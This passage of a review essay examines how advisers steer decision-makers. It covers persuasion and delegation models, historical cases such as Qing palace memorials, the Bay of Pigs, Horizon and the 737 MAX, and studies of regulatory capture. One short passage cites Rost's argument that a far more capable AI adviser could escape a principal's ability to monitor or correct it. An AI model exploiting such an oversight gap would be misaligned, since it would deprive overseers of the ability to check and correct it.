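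A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions in every 100 cases. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate one:

| Out of 100 defendants | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the test points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly one half, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty, she knows how the test works, and the prosecutor reports every result truthfully.

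The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. Without it she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times out of 100. With it she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. As in Romer and Rosenthal's budget votes, the side that designs the choice gets all the benefit. An official does much the same by commissioning an evaluation with a standard of success low enough for a favoured scheme to pass, and then reporting honestly that it passed.

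The principal can protect herself by demanding stronger proof. If the judge convicts only when she is 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor can get just over three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, so convictions fall from 60 to about 33. Robertson found that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge minds a wrongful conviction more than a wrongful acquittal, even if her aversion is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it. If he does, he designs a test that is too weak for her and may get no convictions.

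The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the trick above, half of those convicted were innocent and only 20 per cent of defendants were guilty. If earlier prosecutors revealed everything, 40 per cent of defendants were guilty. An adviser who knows only a minister's past decisions has the same problem, because those decisions also depend on what earlier advisers chose to show her.

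The scheme depends on the prosecutor reporting the test result honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption with the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by the political leader, while the firm reading it can't tell which. The courtroom equivalent is a prosecutor who replaces the result with "guilty" in some fraction of cases. If that fraction is at most three in seven, he can compensate by making the genuine test stricter and still win 60 convictions. Above that, a defendant reported guilty is more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge stops convicting anyone. A moderately unreliable institution may therefore persuade as well as a reliable one, then lose all its influence with slightly more tampering.

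### When silence is bad news

In another family of models, the adviser can withhold evidence but can't forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits this approach to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981.

Suppose officials want a minister to think as well as possible of a scheme. Its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and they hold a document that proves its quality. If they say nothing, she might assume the scheme is average, at 50. But officials with a scheme better than 50 would then show her the document, so she should infer from silence that the scheme is below 50, with an average of about 25. Officials with a scheme at 30 would then show their document too. The same reasoning repeats until only officials with the very worst scheme stay silent. The minister should therefore infer from silence that the scheme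 is the worst possible, and because she does, officials disclose almost everything.

The minister needs to know that the document exists. If she is unsure, silence is ambiguous, and officials with a bad scheme can pass for officials who never had the document. In the example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that officials never had it, those who do have it withhold everything below about 24, roughly the worst quarter of their schemes. The minister then treats silence as meaning about 24. If the chance that officials have no document rises to a half, those who have one withhold everything below about 41.

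The argument also fails if disclosing information takes effort, since officials will then keep back good news that isn't worth the trouble of proving. It fails if the minister doesn't know which way the officials lean, because she can't tell what would count as bad news for them. Experimenters have tested in the laboratory whether people read silence as bad news even under ideal conditions.

Ministers usually don't meet a more basic condition. To notice that a document is missing, a minister must know what question it would have answered. She can be suspicious of a submission that leaves the cost blank, but not of one that leaves out a chemical in the slurry that she has never heard of.

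### When the principal can't check

These models treat the principal as a capable person who lacks one piece of information and knows how far her adviser's interests differ from hers. She and the adviser understand the problem in the same terms, so "medium" or "guilty" means the same to both. Kamenica, in a 2019 review, made explicit the further assumption that the persuaded person understands how the information came about and responds to it rationally. Little (2023), in an overview of persuasion models, likewise assumed that the target understands the speaker's strategy.

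The judge never does worse than she would with no investigation, as long as she can work out how many innocent defendants the test wrongly flags as guilty. If she believes it flags 30 of the 70 innocent defendants and it actually flags all 70, she convicts everyone and is right in only 30 cases out of 100. She would have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

Misjudging the adviser's interests is just as harmful. In the rubber-stamping example with an adviser who always succeeds, a principal who never investigated would get 0.80 instead of 0.82, so the ability to check is worth very little to her if α really is 0.8. If she believes α is 0.8 but it is really 0.3, she investigates as before, succeeds a fifth of the time, and ends up with 0.42. If she had known the true value, she would have investigated much more and got about 0.55. If the adviser's favourite project is worth −0.5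 to her on average, she ends up with −0.22 and would have been better off with no project. Aghion and Tirole's model excludes this last case by assumption, because the principal would otherwise have reason to refuse the adviser's proposal.

Handing over the decision is even riskier if the principal makes the same mistake. A minister who lets officials set the flood wall grant, believing they want £50,000 more than she would when they want £400,000 more, suffers a loss of 0.16, nearly twice what she would lose by ignoring them. In Dessein's result, delegation becomes more attractive as the principal's uncertainty grows relative to the conflict of interest, so the result favours delegating to an adviser who knows vastly more than she does. But she is also least able to measure the bias of such an adviser.

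Access to more advisers does not reliably protect a decision-maker from biased advice. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, models a person who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. A larger supply of experts, or more trustworthy ones, can leave her worse off because biased experts imitate honest ones so that she will stop asking.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argued that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can delegate to central banks or regulators because it can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. An artificial adviser of far greater ability would not fit this assumption, and the relationship may invert because the adviser would understand the principal much better than she understands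 it. Rost's argument is theoretical. It concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority and offers no evidence from any system now in use. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, investigating would become so difficult that E, the principal's effort to inform herself, falls to zero. Her payoff would then depend entirely on α, the degree to which the adviser's interests match hers, which she could no longer estimate.

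The minister might instead judge the adviser by results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, and Rost noted that people can judge this from the authority's track record without understanding its reasoning. They do need to assess that record independently. If the minister gave officials control of the flood wall grant, she could compare their estimate with the final bill, but the two would always match if the officials spent whatever they received. To discover the extra £50,000, she would need to know what the same wall cost somewhere else.

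## Case histories of rulers and ministers who depended on advisers

One well-documented case can prove that advisers have used a mechanism from the models. A good case also shows how the mechanism worked day to day, including who wrote the paper and which fact never reached the person who signed it.

Case histories can't show how often advisers steer the people who formally decide. Suppose officials in one ministry steer the minister in 10 of the 1,000 decisions she signs each year, and officials in another do so in 200. If one decision in each ministry ends in disaster, each will get one inquiry report, and a reader of the two reports couldn't tell which minister was steered more often. Inquiries follow failures, such as the Israeli intelligence failure before the war of October 1973. Hardly anyone investigates a decision that turned out well, even if officials in effect made it for the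 minister, so failures are overrepresented in the record.

### The emperors of China and their paperwork

China's emperors had formal authority over everything but received more reports than one person could read. In 1378 Taizu, the founder of the Ming dynasty, ordered that reports on government business not go to his Secretariat, and in 1380 he abolished the post of chancellor. He then dealt with more than a thousand reports in a typical ten days. Several of his successors did not want to do this work and, according to Macmillan's *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, relied on secretaries and eunuchs to manage the reports.

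The Qing dynasty, which took over China in 1644, kept the Grand Secretariat. Before the emperor saw a routine memorial, an official's formal report to the throne, the Secretariat's staff wrote one or more possible replies on slips of paper. The reply he chose became his decision. *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (Li 2021) explains that the drafters couldn't have kept up without manuals of standard wordings. In a criminal case they might offer the emperor a choice between immediate beheading and referral to a special tribunal. The conventional form of assent was two characters meaning "as recommended".

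One surviving slip, from 1726, concerns Pan Shangzhi, a former official who owed the treasury 8,000 taels of silver and had moved eleven packets of silver by night. The drafters accused him of hiding the money, named the customs superintendent Qingyuan as his accomplice, and proposed sending a vice-president of the Board of Punishments to investigate. The court's chronicle, the *Veritable Records*, gives the emperor's order in almost the same words. We can't tell from the matching texts whether the drafters settled the matter for the emperor or he simply agreed with them. Li notes that emperors sometimes corrected slips.

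The Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, developed a way to correspond with officials without going through the secretaries. An official wrote a "palace memorial" in his own hand, locked it in a box or sealed it in an envelope, and sent it to the palace with a trusted servant. It bypassed the Commission of Transmission, which handled routine memorials, as Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* describes. "It is absolutely imperative that nobody should know about these memorials," the emperor warned. He wrote his answer on the memorial in red ink and sent it back, so nobody else selected what he read or drafted his replies.

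Silas Wu's *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970) dates the system from 1693. Elliott's *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty* (2001) describes more than a hundred earlier examples in Manchu, the dynasty's own language. In 1679, for instance, the emperor secretly asked his general at Mukden whether the region had metals worth mining, and a scribe carried the question by hand. At first only a few Manchu officials had the privilege.

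The Yongzheng emperor let many more officials send him palace memorials than his predecessor, Kangxi, had. About 33,000 survive from Yongzheng's thirteen-year reign, compared with about 10,000 from Kangxi's sixty-one years. These figures exaggerate the growth, because from 1722 officials had to return the originals to the palace, where they were more likely to survive.

A private channel is only as useful to a ruler as the people who report through it. In 1689 a grand secretary wrote to Kangxi, who was away on tour, that roadside traders thought he had surpassed the sage kings of antiquity. The emperor replied, "Acknowledged." Yongzheng made more effort to check on Qingyuan, the customs superintendent in the Pan case. Having heard that Qingyuan had a bad reputation, he repeatedly questioned an official called Zhang Dayou, who insisted that Qingyuan was honest. He then asked a second official,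 Zhang Kai, who also praised Qingyuan, so he left him in his post. Then Nian Xiyao, the next superintendent, accused Qingyuan of a long list of abuses, and the emperor concluded that both informants had lied to protect him. This account of Qingyuan comes from the emperor's own edict, which blames the two informants.

The secret letters soon became too numerous for the emperor to handle without secretaries. The Grand Council, a small group of advisers that grew up around him from the 1720s, took over transmitting and copying the palace memorials. Councillors and their clerks read the incoming reports, summarised them and proposed replies. The historian Beatrice Bartlett, who wrote the standard history of the council, found that Yongzheng's successor, the Qianlong emperor, approved nearly all its high-level policy recommendations.

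That rate of approval doesn't prove that the council ruled. In Bartlett and Kutcher's *Communications to the Editor*, an exchange of letters in a journal, Bartlett argued that ministers needed the emperor's authority and the emperor needed their cooperation, so each limited the other. Both historians accepted that Qianlong could still intervene arbitrarily, as he did in the political campaign of 1748. According to a note in Huang (1994), *The confidential memorial system of the Ch'ing dynasty reconsidered*, Qianlong's favourite, Heshen, demanded copies of the confidential memorials later in the reign. By the nineteenth century the palace memorial had become the ordinary channel, and in 1901 the court abolished the routine memorial. Elliott adds that the routine memorial had itself begun under the Ming as an improvement on an older, less effective form.

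The archives are unusually good evidence of what these emperors thought, because Yongzheng in particular wrote long, unguarded replies in his own hand. The published sources are worse, because grand councillors left council business out of their memoirs and the council's publications office could suppress or alter documents before printing them. The official accounts changed the date of death of Galdan, a Central Asian enemy of Kangxi, to coincide with the advance of the emperor's army. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that prepare decisions to China's chancellors and secretaries.

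### Richard Crossman's ministry

Richard Crossman became Britain's minister of housing and local government in October 1964, when Labour returned to office after thirteen years. He dictated a diary, published after his death as *The Diaries of a Cabinet Minister* (1975–77), in which he described his first days in the job. He compared his new surroundings to a padded cell. His private secretary told him that if he moved a letter from the in-tray to the out-tray without writing on it, the office would deal with it and he need never see it again.

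Crossman's permanent secretary, Dame Evelyn Sharp, knew the field far better than he did. By his account, the new government meant to move land-use planning to another ministry, and he agreed before he understood what his own ministry would lose. Sharp fought the change across Whitehall and kept most of the planning powers. Crossman also learned that committees of officials met before the committees of ministers, so that departments could arrive with an agreed paper. He thought a minister could hardly ever defeat such a paper without the support of the prime minister or the chancellor. The officials' power came mainly from preparing the agenda and the drafts. Crossman saw what they were doing and recorded it each week, but this did not reduce the number of papers he had to get through.

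He didn't always lose. The Rent Act of 1965 gave private tenants back much of the security that an earlier Conservative law had removed. Labour had promised this before the election, so he arrived knowing what he wanted and with the cabinet already committed to it.

The government tried to stop Crossman's diaries from appearing, and in 1975 the Lord Chief Justice refused to ban them, partly because the events were by then ten years old. The diaries are vivid and close to the events, but they are one man's testimony, and Crossman had an argument to prove. In 1963 he had written an introduction to Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* claiming that prime ministers had displaced cabinets, and he intended the diary as material for a book on how Britain was really governed. A minister also has an interest in blaming officials for what he failed to do, and serving officials couldn't answer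 him in public. Two cabinet colleagues, Barbara Castle and Tony Benn, kept diaries that can be used to check the cabinet scenes, though neither sat in his office. The largest gap is that Crossman couldn't record an option that officials had dropped before the paper reached him.

### Kennedy and Cuba, 1961 and 1962

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had inherited the plan and approved it less than three months after taking office. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, led the project and was also the president's main source on whether it would work. The CIA's intelligence analysts had no part in judging it.

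The military chiefs reviewed an early version of the invasion plan and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The general responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, but Kennedy saw the phrase without the odds. Kennedy then asked for a less conspicuous landing, and the planners moved it along the coast to the Bay of Pigs. Under the first plan, the exiles could escape into nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. The new site was some eighty miles from those mountains, across swamp, and Kennedy seems not to have understood that the exiles could no longer escape there.

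Kennedy also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, pointed out that cancelling would leave more than a thousand angry, trained men free to tell everyone that the Americans had lost their nerve. In private notes that a historian published in 1984, Dulles admitted that the planners had expected Kennedy to authorise whatever was needed once the Bay of Pigs landing was in trouble. Kennedy had ruled out using American troops, and he did not change that decision.

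Kennedy heard opposition to the Bay of Pigs plan from outside the CIA. Senator William Fulbright objected to it in front of him, and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in writing, but neither could contradict the CIA on whether the landing would succeed. The failure was public within days, but the reasons took decades to emerge. The CIA kept its inspector general's severe report secret until 1998. The early histories came from Kennedy's own staff, who stressed the bad advice, while CIA veterans blamed him for cancelling an air strike.

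In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of advisers argued over what to do. Most of them leaned at first towards an air strike. He brought in people from outside the government, stayed away from some meetings so that others would speak more freely, and had rival groups write up their plans and criticise each other's. He also asked the air force commander who would lead the strike whether it would destroy every missile, and the commander could not promise that. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The crisis ended with Kennedy publicly pledging not to invade Cuba and privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He concealed the private promise from most of his advisers in the group.

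Kennedy had more options in the Cuban missile crisis, but he still lacked facts that nobody on his side knew. The Americans badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and they didn't know that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The presence of those weapons became public only in 1992.

Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so the evidence is much better than for 1961. The recordings have corrected some participants' accounts, including that of his brother Robert, who appears more cautious in his memoir *Thirteen Days* than he sounds on tape. The psychologist Irving Janis made the two episodes famous as a contrast between bad and good procedure in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). The president was the same in both, but little else was. By 1962 he had been in office eighteen months longer, had learned to distrust the CIA and the military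 chiefs, and had no half-finished operation to inherit. His procedure probably helped, but two cases aren't enough to separate its effect from those differences or from luck.

### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, equipped its branches with Horizon, a computerised accounting system from Fujitsu. When the system showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and some went to prison for losses that had never occurred.

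Sub-postmasters complained for years, and their members of parliament wrote to ministers. McCubbins and Schwartz called this kind of oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, a fire alarm. Ministers had no independent knowledge of the software, so their officials asked the Post Office, and its assurances that the system was sound went into letters that ministers signed. The Post Office was therefore writing much of the reply to complaints about itself. Ministers could also say that running the branches was the company's responsibility, which made it easier not to ask further.

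Ed Davey, the minister responsible for the Post Office from 2010 to 2012, at first refused to meet Alan Bates, the former sub-postmaster who led the sub-postmasters' campaign, but met him later in 2010. Davey has since said that the Post Office lied to him. In 2013 a barrister warned the company that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had supported prosecutions, had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Jo Swinson, the minister at the time, told the public inquiry that nobody had passed this warning to her. The company insisted for years that nobody could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, although Fujitsu's staff could.

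People who didn't depend on the company exposed the truth. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. Bates and more than 500 others sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and a judge-led public inquiry took evidence from ministers, officials and executives.

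The inquiry's evidence is stronger than any diary because it compared internal emails with testimony under oath. But witnesses were recalling events from at least ten years earlier, with their reputations at stake. A former minister's best defence is to say they were misled, and officials and executives had reasons to say they had only passed on what others told them. Even where documents show that a particular person did not pass on a warning, they don't show whether a minister who received it would have acted.

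### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe, to delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. For the 737 MAX, people on Boeing's payroll carried out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. This had an obvious justification, since the FAA could not match Boeing's knowledge of its own aircraft, but it also meant that the FAA depended on Boeing to identify which parts of the design deserved a closer look.

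MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s without expensive simulator training. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in September 2020 after an investigation by the Democratic majority staff of the House of Representatives transport committee, reported that Boeing employees had worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and more training, and had chosen to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

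Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but some of the FAA specialists assessing it still thought it was the weaker version. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had known since a simulator session in 2012 that a pilot who reacted slowly to a false activation could lose the aircraft, and did not give the FAA that result. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, killing 346 people.

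The crashes brought the matter to light. Staff from one party wrote the committee's report, using internal Boeing messages, interviews and whistleblowers' accounts. The report's central charge has outside support. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, the only person to stand trial.

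Lack of information doesn't explain everything the FAA did. Its own specialists had raised safety objections to other features of the aircraft, and its managers had sided with Boeing. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

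## Statistical and field studies of officials and regulators

Statistical studies cover the ordinary decisions that case histories miss, often hundreds at a time. The available records seldom show what officials privately wanted or which options they dropped, so researchers look for situations in which adviser power would affect something they can measure, such as spending per pupil or the length of a statute.

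### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal tested their model on Oregon's school districts, where the rules came close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The state constitution capped what a district could spend without its voters' consent, and in many districts that amount was too low to run the schools. A few districts closed their schools for several months after voters refused to approve more.

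Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the school year 1971–72. They estimated what each district would normally request, given its residents' incomes, the number of pupils per family and how much a dollar of school spending added to a household's tax bill. They then looked for any further effect of the fallback, the budget a district received if voters rejected its proposal. Schools seemed unable to open on less than about $211 a pupil. Districts with a fallback just below that figure proposed 14.3 per cent more than districts with one just above it, with a margin of error from about 4 to 25 per cent. The average proposal was $957 a pupil.

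This fits the model only in part. A setter who knows exactly what voters want should ask for less as the fallback rises, but above the threshold Oregon's districts asked for slightly more, about 2 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal had allowed for this when the setter can't predict who will vote. The data therefore support the claim that a threat to close the schools raises budgets, but not the claim that any cut to the fallback does. Officials also risked losing the vote if they asked for too much. By the study's estimate, asking for $50 too much per pupil cut the yes vote in an average district from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

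Unlike the voter in the model, Oregon's voters apparently didn't know what would happen if they refused a budget. The state gave districts an average of $229 a pupil whether or not the budget passed, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that residents voted as if this money did not exist. Suppose a district could raise $150 a pupil locally without a vote. After a refusal it would have $379, enough to open its schools, but voters who overlooked the aid would expect the schools to close. They would also approve local taxes as though the state were paying nothing, so a dollar of aid added a dollar to school spending and did not lower local taxes. Ladha and colleagues inferred the voters' ignorance from what districts spent, not from asking them, and the margin of error would also allow voters to have noticed two-fifths of the money.

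Oregon let districts hold another vote after voters rejected a budget. All 111 districts eventually passed one, 69 on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. After losing the first vote, 16 districts proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent, although in theory officials should start high and come down after each defeat. Turnout tended to rise in later votes, and in some districts the number of no votes fell even as more people voted, possibly because some residents changed sides as closure came nearer. If so, officials who can repeat the vote gain power from the deadline without having to offer anything new.

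Districts with low fallbacks may differ from the others in unmeasured ways, so a change in the rules offers a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's dollar spending if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter?* found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening closure, as the model predicts. The guarantee took effect statewide at once, so other changes in Oregon in those years could explain some of the difference.

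Officials in large districts seem to use this power more. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, linked budget requests to votes in 544 New York districts in 1975–76, of which 142 lost the first vote. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets close to what the middle voter wanted. The study used enrolment as a stand-in for officials' ambitions, though Romer and colleagues accepted that it might also reflect what voters in larger places want. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that large Oregon districts also used low fallback budgets and implied threats of closure between 1981 and 1986 to get more spending than residents wanted. Unlike the earlier study, it found that large districts used state aid to reduce local property taxes almost dollar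 for dollar.

Barrow and Rouse tested whether school districts overspend by examining whether potential residents valued extra state aid to schools. If a district already spent more than people wanted, more money should not make it more attractive. Potential residents generally valued the aid, and districts did not appear to overspend, except perhaps large ones and those with many poor, less educated or renting residents.

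*Direct Democracy and Administrative Disruption* estimates how losing a tax vote affected Ohio school districts by comparing them with districts where the tax passed. Administrators tried to protect teaching, but spending on it still fell, more teachers left and pupils made slower progress. An official who warns voters that refusing a tax will hurt the schools may therefore be telling the truth and exercising agenda control at the same time.

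### Legislatures with and without staff

Lawmakers can limit what officials do later by writing more detail into the law, if they have people who can write it. In *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) used the length of a statute to measure how little it leaves officials to decide. They compared laws that American states passed in the mid-1990s on one subject, managed care in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They also looked separately at labour laws in parliamentary democracies. State legislatures wrote longer laws when their political opponents held the executive, and when legislators were better paid, which they took as a sign of a professional legislature. Length is a rough measure, since a long statute can give an agency new powers as well as restrict its old ones.

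Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, applied the same reasoning to American presidents. In their theory the president takes the role that officials have in other studies, because the executive branch carries out the laws and knows more than Congress about their effects. They counted the executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to agencies on how to carry out the law, issued each year from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones. They then compared years when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress with years of divided government. Under divided government, presidents issued about 55 per cent more orders before 1945 and about 10 per cent fewer after 1945.

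Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to Congress's growing capacity. In 1914 the committees of both houses had just over 300 staff in total, compared with more than 3,000 a century later. Until 1946, Congress typically borrowed its experts from the federal bureaucracy, so lawmakers who distrusted an agency might have to rely on that agency's staff to draft the law restricting it. Congress set up an audit office in 1921. In 1946 it gave its research service its modern form and allowed each committee up to four professional staff. With that help, Congress could write tighter laws when it opposed the president, which left the president less room to issue orders.

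The evidence for the early period is thin because, although the data cover 40 years, the 55 per cent figure depends on three presidencies. Bolton and Thrower compared each president with himself, to allow for differences in temperament, and only Taft, Wilson and Hoover faced both friendly and hostile Congresses between 1905 and 1944. Wilson's hostile Congress came just after the First World War and Hoover's during the Depression, and controlling for war years and inflation may not account for everything unusual about those times. The later result is also fragile, because it is not statistically significant by the usual standard if the dividing line between the periods moves from 1945 to 1946 or 1947.

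They then replaced the dividing line with direct measures of capacity. In *How spending more money on Congress helps check the Presidents executive power*, a summary for the London School of Economics, they report that under divided government presidents issued more orders when Congress spent little on itself and fewer when it spent more. Congress's spending and staff numbers were both flat until the 1940s and then climbed, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in Washington at the time. American states allow a better comparison because their legislatures differ in capacity at the same time. According to the Hoover Institution, Bolton and Thrower's later book, *Checks in the Balance*, examines thousands of governors' orders and finds the same link between weak legislatures and governors who bypass them.

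Benn (2025) argues in *Participatory unilateralism* that congressional committees can also shape what an executive order does in practice after the president signs it, by using their oversight of the agencies needed to carry it out.

### Training politicians in Uganda

Legislatures with more staff may differ from others in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that capacity caused the difference, but an experiment can. For *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, Raffler (2022) worked with the Ugandan government on an experiment in 260 local governments. In some of them, local politicians received training on their powers and on government procedures, along with detailed budget and spending figures for their area. These politicians had the legal right to supervise local officials but often lacked the means. Nagawa's summary of the study, *a fear of oversight*,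 adds that the politicians rely on better-educated officials who can evade monitoring.

Politicians who received the training and figures monitored officials more closely, and public services improved, but only where the local leadership was not aligned with the ruling party. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda* reports that an overall index of oversight rose by 0.27 standard deviations in those areas, which would move a local government from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Politicians' access to documents rose by 0.24 standard deviations. Their measured knowledge rose by only 0.04, so the gain probably came less from learning the rules than from having the documents and a reason to ask for more.

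In areas under ruling-party control, the same information had no measurable effect. Raffler argues that politicians there, despite their formal authority and better information, preferred not to look for mismanagement of funds because finding it would embarrass their own party.

The training was assigned at random, which makes this the strongest design in the section. Ruling-party control was not random, however, so the areas the party controlled may differ from the others in wealth or in the quality of their officials. Raffler's *Online Appendices for Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* also list departures from the pre-experiment plan, including on how to analyse differences between areas. The finding that training worked only in some places therefore deserves more caution than the finding that it can work.

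### Staff who misjudge and officials who guess

A politician with a large staff depends on what the staff believe. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional aides to estimate how many of their member's constituents supported particular policies, such as background checks on gun buyers, and compared the answers with estimates of local opinion from large surveys. Aides were often badly wrong, especially those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information. Aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their views.

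Only about a hundred aides replied, roughly one in ten of those approached, and they may not be typical. The study also can't show how the errors affected members' votes. But it identifies a way members can be misinformed without anyone in their offices misleading them, which formal models of biased advisers leave out. Even a loyal aide who wants exactly what the member wants passes on a view that interest groups have helped to shape.

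British officials spend much of their time working out what ministers want. For *Policy Bureaucracy*, Page and Jenkins (2005) interviewed well over a hundred mid-ranking civil servants, several grades below those who meet ministers every day. These officials wrote policy documents, filled in the details of laws and negotiated with outside groups, often with little direct instruction. They inferred the minister's wishes from speeches, manifestos, earlier decisions and remarks passed on by colleagues. They referred choices that looked politically sensitive to their superiors.

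Page and Jenkins also found that many of these officials weren't experts in their subject. They changed posts every few years and learned each new field on the job. Their influence came from doing detailed work that nobody above them had time for, rather than from the superior technical knowledge Weber attributed to officials. A minister who wants to know why a clause is worded as it is may therefore have to find someone four grades down who has since moved to another department.

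The interviews support Friedrich's idea of anticipated reactions, since officials said they tried to write what the minister would have approved. But the interviews can't show how often the officials guessed correctly, because people describing their own work have reason to present themselves as loyal, and a middle-ranking official who misread a minister might not find out.

### Regulators who depend on industry

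A regulator can be in the same position as a minister if the companies it regulates are its best source of information. Regulatory capture means steering a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. A company with millions at stake will study a rule and lobby over it, while each customer loses too little to make that worthwhile.

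Stigler tested whether organised interests shape regulation by studying the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railway journeys were long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. These results fit the idea, but they don't show whether lawmakers gave way to pressure or believed what the industries told them.

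Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) models lawmakers who can either leave an industry alone or hand it to an agency that has difficulty learning what its rules will do except from the industry itself. The more complex the subject, the more the agency depends on the industry and the closer its rules come to what the industry wants. Lawmakers who foresee this may decide not to regulate at all. The model fits the US Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing over the 737 MAX, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure how common such dependence is.

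In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for that dependence in the Environmental Protection Agency's files on about 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from industrial plants. Before the agency published a draft rule, companies and their associations contacted it well over a hundred times as often as environmental and other public-interest groups did. Once a draft was open for public comment, industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, and many rules drew none from public-interest groups. Most of the significant changes the agency then made weakened the rules.

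Contact with industry is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. An agency that wants to know what a filter costs has to ask the people who run the plant, and a hundred factories will naturally write more letters than three environmental groups. Wagner and colleagues could also count only the contacts that the agency had recorded. Their most useful finding is that officials spend months or years settling a draft with help from one side before American procedure guarantees objections a public hearing.

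Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared what commenters asked for with what changed between the draft and final versions of about 30 rules, using almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and showed no similar tendency towards other groups. Thirty rules is a small sample, though, and business may have sent better evidence as well as more comments. The study also starts with the published draft, so it can't detect any influence industry had while officials were writing it.

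In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that to prove capture, a researcher must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to be a plausible cause. Without a standard for the public interest, a researcher cannot tell an agency that accepted a company's good argument from one that gave in to the company. The air-pollution and comment studies provide evidence that access was unequal and that rules moved in industry's direction, but neither establishes what the right rule would have been.

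Carpenter had already given a reason for such strictness. *Protection without Capture* (2004) models how regulators approve new products such as medicines. In the model, large, established companies can get faster approvals even from a regulator that doesn't favour them, because the regulator knows them better and has less to find out. A researcher who saw only the approval times might wrongly conclude that these companies had captured the agency. But the strict test can miss real capture, because the party accused of it usually holds the records of its own intentions. A careful company can therefore steer a regulator for years without leaving the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

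### When politicians keep control

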